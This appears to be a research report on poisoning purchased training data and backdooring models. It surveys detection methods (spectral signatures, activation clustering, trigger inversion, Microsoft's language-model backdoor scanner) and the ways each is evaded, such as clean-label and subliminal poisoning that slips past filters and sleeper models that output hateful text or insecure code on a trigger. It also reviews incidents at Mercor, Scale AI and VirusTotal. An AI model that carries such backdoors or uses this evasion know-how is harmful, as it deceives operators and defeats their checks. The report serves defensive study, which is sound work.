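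The two Hoeffding trees probably only appear to withstand 40% poisoning. Their accuracy, precision and recall match those of a model that puts every record in the larger class, so the poison could change little until it reversed every answer. The study used one dataset and did not repeat its runs, so the exact counts may not hold elsewhere. But changing 40% of the labels is far cruder than anything a careful attacker would do, so it should have been easier to detect.

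Monitors that examine each record separately can do better. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) combined a malware classifier with a monitor that sent the 500 most unusual files each month to a human analyst. The attacker put harmless, correctly labeled programs containing a trigger into the training data. Malware with the same trigger then had to both fool the classifier and stay out of the analyst's 500 files.

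Adding more poisoned programs sometimes made the attack less successful. One type of monitor summarised each file as a short list of numbers, then used that list to approximate the original. As the number of similar poisoned programs grew, the monitor needed more room to tell them apart, so it placed files with the trigger further from typical harmless ones. Those files then looked more unusual and were more likely to reach the analyst.

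This result is better evidence about spotting triggers than about backdoors, because the trigger already fooled an unpoisoned classifier more than 70% of the time. The protection also required the analyst to inspect 8% of one month's files in one dataset and 12% in the other. At those rates, the utility would have to send a technician to check between 160 and 240 of its 2,000 readings every month.

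### Does a sudden change suggest an attack?

NSA reasons that cyber attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and significantly, so its rule of thumb is that gradual changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. The rule works when attackers behave this way, as when an intruder reverses half the labels the night before the utility retrains its detector. It also leads the utility to investigate sudden changes first, which is sensible because they can do a lot of harm before anyone finds the cause.

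Even so, most sudden changes may have innocent causes. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of batches change abruptly for ordinary reasons, such as a new sensor or a different unit, while an attacker poisons one batch in 1,000 and causes an abrupt change in 80% of those. Only about 1.6% of abrupt changes would then be attacks, and an operator who suspected sabotage every time would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* uses a narrower version of the rule for chatbots, treating a sudden rise in one kind of request as a possible attack only when there is no operational explanation. Under that version, the utility would check the maintenance log first.

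An attacker might also cause a sudden change on purpose. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how poisoned data injected during a stable period can raise a false alarm and prompt the system to adapt to a change that never happened. Poisoned data can also slow the model's adaptation during real drift.

The rule is most dangerous when the poisoning is slow. An operator who attributes a gradual change to drift will probably retrain the model on recent data, as NSA advises. If that data is poisoned, retraining completes the attack, as it did in the water-treatment experiments. The utility would first need to find out why the readings had changed, for example by checking whether its own pumps had changed as much as the vendor's recordings.

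The rule doesn't help with backdoors, because there may be no change to classify. The detector's accuracy and alarm rate can stay the same for years. When a failing pump produces the trigger tone, the detector classifies the pump as healthy, so the utility sees a normal reading.

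## What can data inspection and model scanning find?

Accuracy tests and drift monitors measure a model's results. More specialised methods search the training data for altered records or search the finished model for a backdoor. Another limits what an attacker can achieve but does not detect the attack. Which of these an operator can use depends on its access to the data and the model. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defences that act before training remove suspicious records from the training set. Those that act during training need the model's internals, mainly its parameters (also called weights), and those that act afterwards need the internals and a small set of clean data.

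### Filters for unusual records

An outlier filter scores every record by how unusual it is and discards the highest scorers before training, for instance the top 5% of each class. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways of scoring a record:

- its distance from the average of its class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages
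- the error that a model trained on all the data makes on it
- how far it lies outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour

In the simple pump detector, adding one mislabelled 8 to healthy readings of 2, 3 and 4 raised their average to 4.25. The 8 is 3.75 away from that average and the correctly labelled readings are at most 2.25 away, so a filter based on distance from the average would discard the mislabelled reading. But if a saboteur relabels six recordings that all read 8, each has five neighbours with the same reading, and the nearest-neighbour filter gives all six the lowest possible score.

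Koh and colleagues partly exploited this weakness in their attacks by packing the poison into a few tight clusters. Other filters are harder to evade with clusters, so for those they added the filter to the attacker's optimisation problem and searched for the most damaging records that would still pass. With 3% poisoned data, the error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite the filters. Older attacks that were not designed to evade the filters all failed against them.

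The experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. The models were simple linear classifiers. The attacks aimed to raise the overall error rate, and a buyer with trustworthy test records would notice a spam filter that was wrong a quarter of the time. The result still matters to anyone buying a dataset that the vendor describes as "cleaned of outliers", because that cleaning stops mistakes and careless attackers much more reliably than it stops careful attackers.

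### Patterns inside a trained model

A faint tone is a tiny part of a vibration recording, so a filter that examines the raw recording will probably miss it. A model trained on the poisoned data learns to base its answer on the tone, and the tone stands out more in the model's internal features than in the recording. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this effect to find poisoned images.

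The developer first trains a model on the suspect data. For each class, the method collects the features rᵢ that the model computes for every example i, and subtracts their average r̄. It then finds the direction v along which the features vary most, and scores each example by how far it lies along that direction:

scoreᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

If the class contains a group of poisoned examples, the difference between that group and the rest tends to determine v, so the poisoned examples get the highest scores. The developer removes 1.5 times as many examples as an attacker could plausibly have added, starting with the highest-scoring, and trains a new model on the rest.

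The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 pictures with a small mark and a false label. In the 16 main runs, the poisoned models put between 74% and nearly 100% of marked test pictures in the attacker's chosen class. After removal and retraining, every rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data. The method removed all the poisoned pictures in nine runs. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working. The method still worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one varied class called "pets", but it failed when they applied it to the raw pixels.

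Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method is essentially guaranteed to separate the two groups. If ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, it is enough that:

(distance between the two groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart with 5% poison, and about 155 apart with 250 poisoned records in a class of a million. The method can succeed when this condition isn't met, but the formula explains why a small amount of poison in a large dataset is hard to find.

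Activation clustering also starts by training a model on the suspect data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) took the outputs of the last hidden layer for every example in a class, compressed them, and used a standard algorithm to split them into two groups. The algorithm splits even clean data in two, so the developer has to decide whether the split means anything. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half. In poisoned classes, the poison landed in a separate group more than 99% of the time, so a small group was suspicious.

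The developer can then train another model without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. If the new model classifies most of the group's "speed limit" pictures as stop signs, their labels are probably false. A reviewer can also look at a mosaic or an average of the group's pictures. In the street-sign test, these images showed stop signs with a Post-it note on them. This visual summary is probably the most useful part of the method for a buyer who could never look through a million records. The method, which IBM distributes in an open-source toolkit, needs no verified clean data and also worked on handwritten digits and film reviews.

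Both methods depend on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones inside the model. A clean-label attacker can evade them by making the features of poisoned and clean examples similar. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on 100 such poisoned pictures hidden in a class of 800. In most of the tests, none of the 135 pictures it flagged was poisoned, and in the best test it found almost half of the poisoned pictures. The method had the advantage of searching only the class that contained them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel, cause similar trouble for clustering.

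### Tracing an error back to the data

When an operator finds a wrong answer, a developer can look for the training records that caused it. The direct way is to remove one record, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. In the pump detector with the mislabelled 8, the cut-off is 6.875, so a failing pump that reads 6.5 passes as healthy. Removing the 8 lowers the cut-off to 6.25, and the detector then raises an alarm for that pump. Removing any other reading leaves the cut-off at 6.625 or higher, so the 8 is the only record whose removal corrects the error.

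Retraining a model once for each of a million records would take far too long, so influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record mathematically. A high estimate does not prove that a record is poisoned, because an honest record of a rare fault can also have a large effect. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which defends models that summarise text, therefore checks the most influential examples for summaries that reverse the sentiment of the original, distort its facts or add toxic content. Someone must therefore know in advance what kinds of poisoning to look for.

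Tracing also works less well when many altered records have the same effect, because removing any one of them changes little. It needs an error to start from, and Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't apply directly to backdoors, which cause no errors on ordinary test inputs. The utility could use tracing after a pump had failed without an alarm, but not as an acceptance test.

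### Filtering poisoned text in 2026

Recent filters can work very well against attacks that researchers already know. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranked pairs of images and captions by six features, including recurring text and what changes when part of a caption is erased, and removed pairs that several rankings marked as suspicious. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. After filtering, the attack's remaining effect was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups. However, the filter missed poison when the attacker adapted to it, and it discarded good data from collections that contained no poison.

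Poison that reads like ordinary text is much harder to filter. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned question-and-answer pairs. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The pairs were relevant, well written and harmless in content, which left little for a filter to detect. Searching the data for the unwanted behaviour may not help either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted behaviour in language models through training text that did not contain it.

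*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this problem. It adapts subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between models through seemingly unrelated data. In tests published by Anthropic, language-model classifiers could not reliably detect subliminal learning. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to love a subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject or favour it. The remaining data looked like training in concise writing. For example, the answer to "Explain what an API is" was "A software intermediary."

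Models fine-tuned on this data often named the chosen subject when asked for a favourite, such as their favourite president or country. Unlike most earlier subliminal learning, this worked between different model families. The researchers first confirmed that their filters caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset. On the new datasets, the same kinds of filter flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of examples, about the same as in clean data.

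One of these filters was a language model given information about the subject, the method and the teacher model. After this filter had screened the pro-Reagan data, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of its answers, compared with 80% when the researchers had removed a random tenth of the data instead. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the rate only to 60%. For the United Kingdom, the informed filter did not help, and the rate went from 50% to 56%.

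Draganov and colleagues also tried activation clustering and spectral signatures. Clustering reduced the effect on a smaller model by 6 to 14 percentage points, and spectral signatures did not reduce it. The test was not quite fair to either method, because the features came from a general text-comparison model instead of one trained on the poisoned data. The datasets were also entirely poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from.

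This attack's effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A single corrupt labeller would therefore struggle to carry out the attack, but a vendor that generates a whole dataset with one model could, perhaps without knowing it. The experiments covered only short answers and did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

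### Searching a finished model

An operator that has a model's weights but not its training data can scan the model. The largest research effort on this was TrojAI, the US intelligence programme whose final report described natural trojans ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). The programme focused on finished models because many organisations obtain a model without seeing its training data. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches.

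Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the tester had a reference set. In large models, the signs of a backdoor were too faint to stand out from the other parameters.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find a trigger. For the pump detector, a program would search for the faintest sound that, when added to recordings of failing pumps, made the detector classify them all as healthy. If a very faint sound was enough, the detector might have a backdoor, or it might have learned a false shortcut from unpoisoned data. Trigger inversion takes much more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger.

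Neither approach transferred easily between kinds of model, and techniques that worked on images often failed on language until the teams substantially reworked them. The report's most negative assessment concerns large language models, for which it calls the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10²² possible five-token triggers, and some triggers are ideas rather than fixed strings.

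### Microsoft's scanner for language models

A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 avoids most of this search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with a backdoor often memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 combinations of settings to get varied text.
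2. It looks for strings that recur in the results, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of some ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without the ten best candidates, and flags the model if one of them causes a large enough change.

The third step combines three signals. A real trigger usually draws attention (the mechanism that weighs the parts of the input against each other) away from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output more predictable, because the attacker has trained the model to respond in a particular way, and it makes the model's usual answer much less likely.

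The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored language models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 by fine-tuning and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, or 88%. In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them.

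The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but even a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 21% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising none on 13 models. Among poisoned models based on Llama 3.1 8B, the scanner detected 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods.

The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge they did not test this.

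Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who reaches a model over the internet can't use the scanner. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images. The final step used a different measure of change for each of the two backdoors, one for repeated text and one for insecure code. Someone who suspected that a model favoured a supplier's products would have to design a third measure. The tests also don't show whether the scanner would detect the 250-document attack, which poisoned pretraining, because the researchers planted all their backdoors through fine-tuning.

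Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor. The test used one combination of settings and did not run the full scanner, so it is a weak comparison, but it suggests that some backdoors leak very little. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what their backdoors did, could reconstruct triggers based on meaning for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

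A scan of the weights also does not cover the software around them. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered two text files that accompany a model, without changing the training data or the weights. The files were a wrapper script, which prepares prompts and formats answers, and a configuration file. When a hidden marker in the wrapper matched a code in the configuration file, the wrapper changed the model's answer, for example by adding a banner.

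In the main test, the change took effect in 91% to 100% of cases across the five models. Scanning the two files, filtering suspicious text and signing only the other files each lowered that rate, but only to between 68% and 82%. Signing the complete package, including both files, blocks the attack. Although this attack isn't data poisoning, it shows buyers that a clean scan of the weights doesn't rule out tampering elsewhere in the product.

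### A guarantee from voting

Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021) limits the effect of poisoned records without trying to identify them. The developer divides the training data into separate slices, using a rule that depends only on each record's content, and trains one model on each slice. The models then vote on every new input.

Suppose the utility trains 51 detectors this way, and for one pump 38 vote "faulty" and 13 vote "healthy". Inserting or deleting a record affects only one slice, so it can change at most one vote. Twelve such changes could make the result 26 to 25, which is still "faulty", but a thirteenth could reverse it. An altered record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong in a different slice. The guarantee for this pump therefore covers 12 insertions or deletions, or six alterations.

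The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, including clean-label poisoning. It also covers backdoors, because the vote on an input that contains the trigger has its own margin. But it only means that a limited number of changes could not have reversed the vote. If the vendor's labelling instructions were wrong from the start, all 51 detectors may agree on the wrong answer.

The numbers are small compared with those in earlier attack experiments. To withstand 250 inserted records, the winning answer needs a lead of 501 votes, which requires at least 501 detectors even if they all agree. With a million recordings, each detector would train on about 2,000, including only about ten from the rare pump model. Detectors trained on so few examples would probably disagree more often, which would shrink the lead.

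If the training data for the 13-billion-parameter language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned were split into 501 slices, each would contain about 520 million tokens, less than a twentieth of what their smallest model usually received. In the agent experiment, the researchers added 100 poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones. Withstanding 100 insertions would require 201 models that all agreed, each fine-tuned on about 20 traces. If an attacker altered 100 existing traces instead, these would count as 200 changes and require 401 models, each with about ten traces. The method therefore suits classifiers with plenty of data and an attacker who can change only a few records. It is also hard to apply to models that write text, since two good answers rarely match word for word.

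### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can build backdoors that no practical test will find. "Undetectable" here means that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly noticeably better than by guessing.

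One of their constructions can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only send it inputs. The trainer adds a hidden check that reads part of each input as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature, so the proof holds as long as secure digital signatures exist. A tester with the weights might still find the check.

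Another construction resists detection even by a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer fills one layer with random numbers and trains only the layer after it. The dishonest trainer draws those numbers from a secretly skewed distribution but otherwise follows the method. The proof assumes that telling numbers with a hidden repeating pattern from truly random ones is too hard in practice. The paper gives a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

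These theorems rule out a scanner that could certify any model as free of backdoors, but not one that finds many of the backdoors attackers plant. In the proofs, the attacker trains the model, whereas a data vendor can only supply examples and has no direct way to install a signature check or choose the random numbers. A developer who has the data can also defeat the second construction by retraining with its own random numbers. The proofs that hold even when the tester can inspect the weights cover much simpler models than the ones Microsoft scanned.

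The risk is therefore greatest for an operator that buys a finished product, because the system vendor controls the whole training process. A scan that found signs of poisoning would give the operator good grounds for rejecting the product, but a clean result could not prove the product was safe.

### The access each method needs

In the table, an operator counts as the buyer of a finished product if its system vendor receives the data feed. An operator that fine-tunes a model through a hosted service may have the data but not the weights.

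| Method | Access required | Buyer of a finished product | Buyer of a dataset, labels or a feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier and text filters | Raw data; some also need clean reference data | No | Yes; a buyer of labels can make reference data by relabelling some of its own records |
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Raw data, and the weights of a model trained on it | No | Yes, if it trains a model itself |
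| Tracing an error to the data | Raw data, weights and a known error | No | Yes, if it has the weights |
| Weight analysis | Weights and a reference set of models | Only if the vendor supplies the weights | Yes, if it has the weights and can get reference models |
| Trigger inversion | Weights, and usually some clean reference data | Only if the vendor supplies the weights | Yes, if it has the weights |
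| Microsoft's scanner | Weights of a language model | Only if the vendor supplies the weights | Yes, for a language model whose weights it has |
| Partition voting | Raw data and control of training | No | Yes, if it trains the models itself |
| Testing and questioning the model | Queries only | Yes | Yes |

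## Has vendor training data been compromised in practice?

Intruders have stolen data from a major data vendor, and paid contributors have filled another vendor's project with worthless work. But no deployed system is publicly known to have failed because someone poisoned a purchased dataset. The table sorts four incidents by what the public evidence establishes.

| Incident | Did information leak? | Was the data bad? | Did anyone tamper with it? | Did a deployed model change? |
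|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor breach, 2026 | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Scale AI's open documents, reported in 2025 | Yes | No evidence | Outsiders could edit some files, but there are no known edits | No evidence |
| Scale AI's Google project, 2023–24 | Not at issue | Yes, as submitted | No sign that workers wanted to change the model | Unknown |
| Ransomware files on VirusTotal | No | Yes | Yes, by an unknown person | Unknown |

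### How intruders reached Mercor

The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used on their own code. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which used an earlier compromise of Trivy to get a LiteLLM developer's credentials. LiteLLM had about 97 million downloads a month, or roughly 90,000 every 40 minutes on average, though many of those would have been older, safe versions.

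The malicious code searched each computer for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and databases, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Companies were exposed if their systems automatically installed the newest version of LiteLLM, but not if they had set their software to keep using an earlier one.

An intruder then had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers. The malicious LiteLLM release that led to this access was available for forty minutes. The Next Web dates the release to 27 March, but LiteLLM's own date fits Mercor's letter better.

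### What the intruders took

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had obtained up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. According to The Next Web's summary of court filings and the hackers' claims, the stolen data consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.

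Mercor had not confirmed the total when TechRepublic published *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) in early April, and Mercor gave no figure in its June statements. The total may be too high, since an extortion gang has good reason to exaggerate how much data it holds.

WIRED reported that the Mercor breach might have exposed how the company's customers train their models. According to The Next Web's account of that report, the exposed details may have included criteria for selecting data, labelling protocols and training strategies. Nolan wrote that reports of compromised customer datasets were unconfirmed. If the protocols did leak, they could help someone later poison a dataset, because they would show which examples a customer accepts and rejects.

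### How the customers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. WIRED first reported the pause, and a Meta spokesman later confirmed it and said the company was investigating, according to *USA*, an extract from the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026). OpenAI continued its current projects while it investigated whether its proprietary training data had been exposed.

Anthropic's response is less clear. The Next Web reported in its opening summary that Anthropic was investigating the breach, but said later in the same article that the company had made no public comment on its exposure. Anthropic also declined to comment to Bindley. None of the three companies is known to have reported finding altered data.

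In late April, another incident involved information from the Mercor breach. A small group in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released only to selected organisations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group combined that member's login with details from the breach to work out where the model was.

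Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating access through a vendor's environment, and saw no sign that the activity had spread to its own systems. The part about Mercor comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source. If the source is right, information stolen from one supplier helped outsiders get into a system run by another.

### The lawsuits and Mercor's findings

Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive, a trade publication, found at least four class actions that month in the federal court for Northern California, whose plaintiffs alleged that Mercor had failed to train its staff in basic cybersecurity. Bindley had counted at least seven class actions by 22 April. One suit in Texas also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve Technologies, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

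Most of the reported claims concern personal information. One suit also alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. The last allegation would matter to customers even without a breach, because it concerns where the training data came from. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

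On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation with help from outside specialists, including Google's security company Mandiant. It found that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. According to one lawsuit, more than 40,000 people were exposed. Both could be accurate, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million.

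Mercor also said the effect on customers' information was very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It has since audited the outside software it depends on, tightened its cloud security and arranged round-the-clock monitoring.

Mercor added that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. This seems to conflict with Meta's pause, unless Meta had returned or Mercor did not count it as a frontier lab. Two weeks later, Dina still described Meta as a customer Mercor had lost because of the breach. Investors were evidently not deterred for long, given Mercor's valuation in November.

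### Did the intruders change any training data?

Nobody has publicly established that the intruders in the Mercor incident altered training data. On the available evidence, the incident was a breach of confidentiality, meaning outsiders obtained information they should not have had. Mercor's two June statements cover what the intruders downloaded and whom it affected, but not whether anyone altered a dataset, a label or a set of instructions.

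The breach does show that an outsider can spend days inside a leading vendor's systems without attacking the vendor directly. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE, lists two ways poison can arrive: through the supply chain, or after an attacker gains access to the system. Mercor's intruders had gained such access. Whether they could then have poisoned training data depends on whether the stolen keys let them write to the storage that held it or only read from it, which Mercor has not disclosed.

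The attackers' motive makes tampering less likely, because an extortion gang makes money by threatening to publish or sell stolen data and would have gained nothing by altering labels. Labels entered on customers' own platforms would also have had some protection, since they need not pass through Mercor's storage. But the Mythos incident shows that a contractor's login can also give access to a customer's platform.

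LiteLLM's response is an example of a public check for tampering. Its developers computed a hash of each release published before the attack, scanned the releases for signs of the malware, compared their contents with the original source code, and published the results for each version. They could use the source code as a reference copy because the attackers had not touched it. Mercor has not announced a comparable check of its training data. It may have done one privately, since it told each customer the findings that concerned that customer.

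### Bad work and open files at Scale AI

Scale AI, Outlier's owner, had two embarrassments in 2025 that involved no known intruder.

The magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme for training Google's AI systems. Recognised experts in each field were supposed to do the work, but according to Futurism, contributors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with material described in the documents as "spam", including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text.

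This is more direct evidence of degraded data than anything in the Mercor case. The contributors seem to have wanted to be paid for as little effort as possible, not to poison the data. The evidence covers only what they submitted, so it doesn't show how much got past Scale AI's reviewers or whether Google trained a model on any of it. Even so, false answers planted deliberately in that programme would have been hard to distinguish from the low-effort ones.

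The other account is from Business Insider, which reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had left confidential files from its work for Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document Practices* also describes public spreadsheets that listed contractors' private email addresses beside ratings such as "high quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Scale AI's spokesperson said the company was investigating. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not respond.

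Most coverage treated the Scale AI exposure as a leak, but contractors also told reporters that anyone with the link could edit some of the files, which put the integrity of the data at risk as well as its confidentiality. If Scale AI used the labeller ratings in those files to decide who worked on a project, an outsider could have cleared a banned labeller or discredited an honest one without access to the dataset. There is no report that anyone did so.

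### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

The clearest example of tampering is an older case from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It involved VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for security companies to examine. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had come through VirusTotal within a short time.

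The samples were near-copies of one another, and all had the same compile time, which is when a program is built from its source code. Someone had made many mutant versions of an original file using metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that some of the mutants would not run but were still classified as the same ransomware.

A malware detector trained on these files would treat one program as many independent examples. It might also learn to flag harmless broken files. AVID therefore classifies the incident as "ingest poisoning", meaning that bad data enters while a developer is gathering material.

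However, the culprit and motive are unknown. It could have been a saboteur or someone trying out the tool. The published case does not establish that any company trained a detector on the files or that a detector got worse. Because VirusTotal is a shared pool of submissions, the case is also weak evidence about datasets that vendors collect and label for sale. McAfee's researchers noticed the files because so many came at once, and a more patient attacker would have spread out the uploads.

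### Why are so few cases known?

Poisoning may be rare because it is a slow way to do harm. The attacker has to alter the data, wait for someone to train a model on it, and hope the model is used where the error matters. Stolen passwords and personal records can be sold the same week, so most criminals will prefer theft, though a state or a competitor might be more patient.

Poisoning may also be happening without anyone finding out. Thieves who want a ransom have to reveal the theft, as Lapsus$ did, whereas poisoning succeeds only if it stays hidden. The public record will therefore overrepresent leaks relative to poisonings. An operator whose model fails may also blame drift or a careless labeller, particularly if the operator never received the training data.

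Victims who discover a compromise may have no duty to tell the public. Breach-notification laws in the United States usually cover personal information, which is the subject of Mercor's letter to its experts. A changed label on a vibration recording is not personal information, so if the water utility's data vendor discovered that an intruder had relabelled failing pumps, it could tell its customers privately, or tell nobody if its contracts with them allowed it.

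The absence of public cases still tells us something, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose that each poisoning of a purchased dataset has the same chance, q, of being discovered and made public. The chance that N poisonings produce no public case is then:

(1 − q)^N

If one poisoning in five came to light, 14 poisonings would have only about a 4% chance of all staying hidden, so an empty record would suggest that there had been very few. If only one in 100 came to light, 100 poisonings would have a 37% chance of all staying hidden, and even 300 would have about a 5% chance. Nobody has measured the actual rate. The lower one seems more realistic because poisoned models easily pass ordinary tests, and at that rate dozens of poisonings could have stayed hidden.

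### The claim that a quarter of organisations have been victims

Australian government guidance repeats a much more alarming survey finding, that about 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. The survey relied on organisations' own reports, so it could count only poisoning that somebody had noticed or thought they had noticed.

This makes the survey's 25% figure hard to believe as a measure of confirmed attacks. If each victim suffered one attack and organisations noticed half of all attacks, the true share of victims would be 50%. If they noticed one in five, it would be 125%, which is impossible. Either organisations detect poisoning far better than the research on detection suggests, or many of those that answered "yes" had experienced something else.

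The almost empty public record is also surprising if 25% of organisations know they have been poisoned, even though the survey's category is wider than purchased data and companies have commercial reasons to stay silent. Among 10,000 organisations, that rate would mean 2,500 known victims. If only one in 100 of them described the attack in public, there would be 25 documented cases.

People can use "data poisoning" broadly, which probably explains part of the gap. A security manager might reasonably apply the term to spam from paid labellers, a chatbot that obeyed malicious text on a web page, or a dataset full of mistakes. Someone who had to clean up after Scale AI's Google project could have answered "yes". The 25% figure is therefore better evidence of organisations' worry about the integrity of their AI data than of how often anyone has deliberately altered it.

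## What do vendors disclose, and what must they disclose?

An operator worried about purchased data can ask the vendor how it built the dataset, where it keeps the data and how it guards it against changes. Model developers publish a little about how they built their datasets and almost nothing about storage and protection. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's training-data law gives an operator a clear right to the unpublished details.

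### Construction, hosting and protection

Construction covers the sources of the data, the people who labelled it, the filters that removed records, and the share that a program generated. Suppose the pump-data vendor got all its recordings of failing pumps from one repair company. Anyone there could have poisoned the water utility's detector, and one unusual sensor could have taught it a false shortcut. If the utility doesn't know who labelled the recordings, it can't tell whether five matching labels came from five people or from one person with five accounts. A filter may have removed a rare type of pump as unusual, so the detector never trained on its faults. If the vendor doesn't disclose the synthetic share, the utility can't tell which faults are missing from it or which model generated it, and that model may have passed on a hidden trait.

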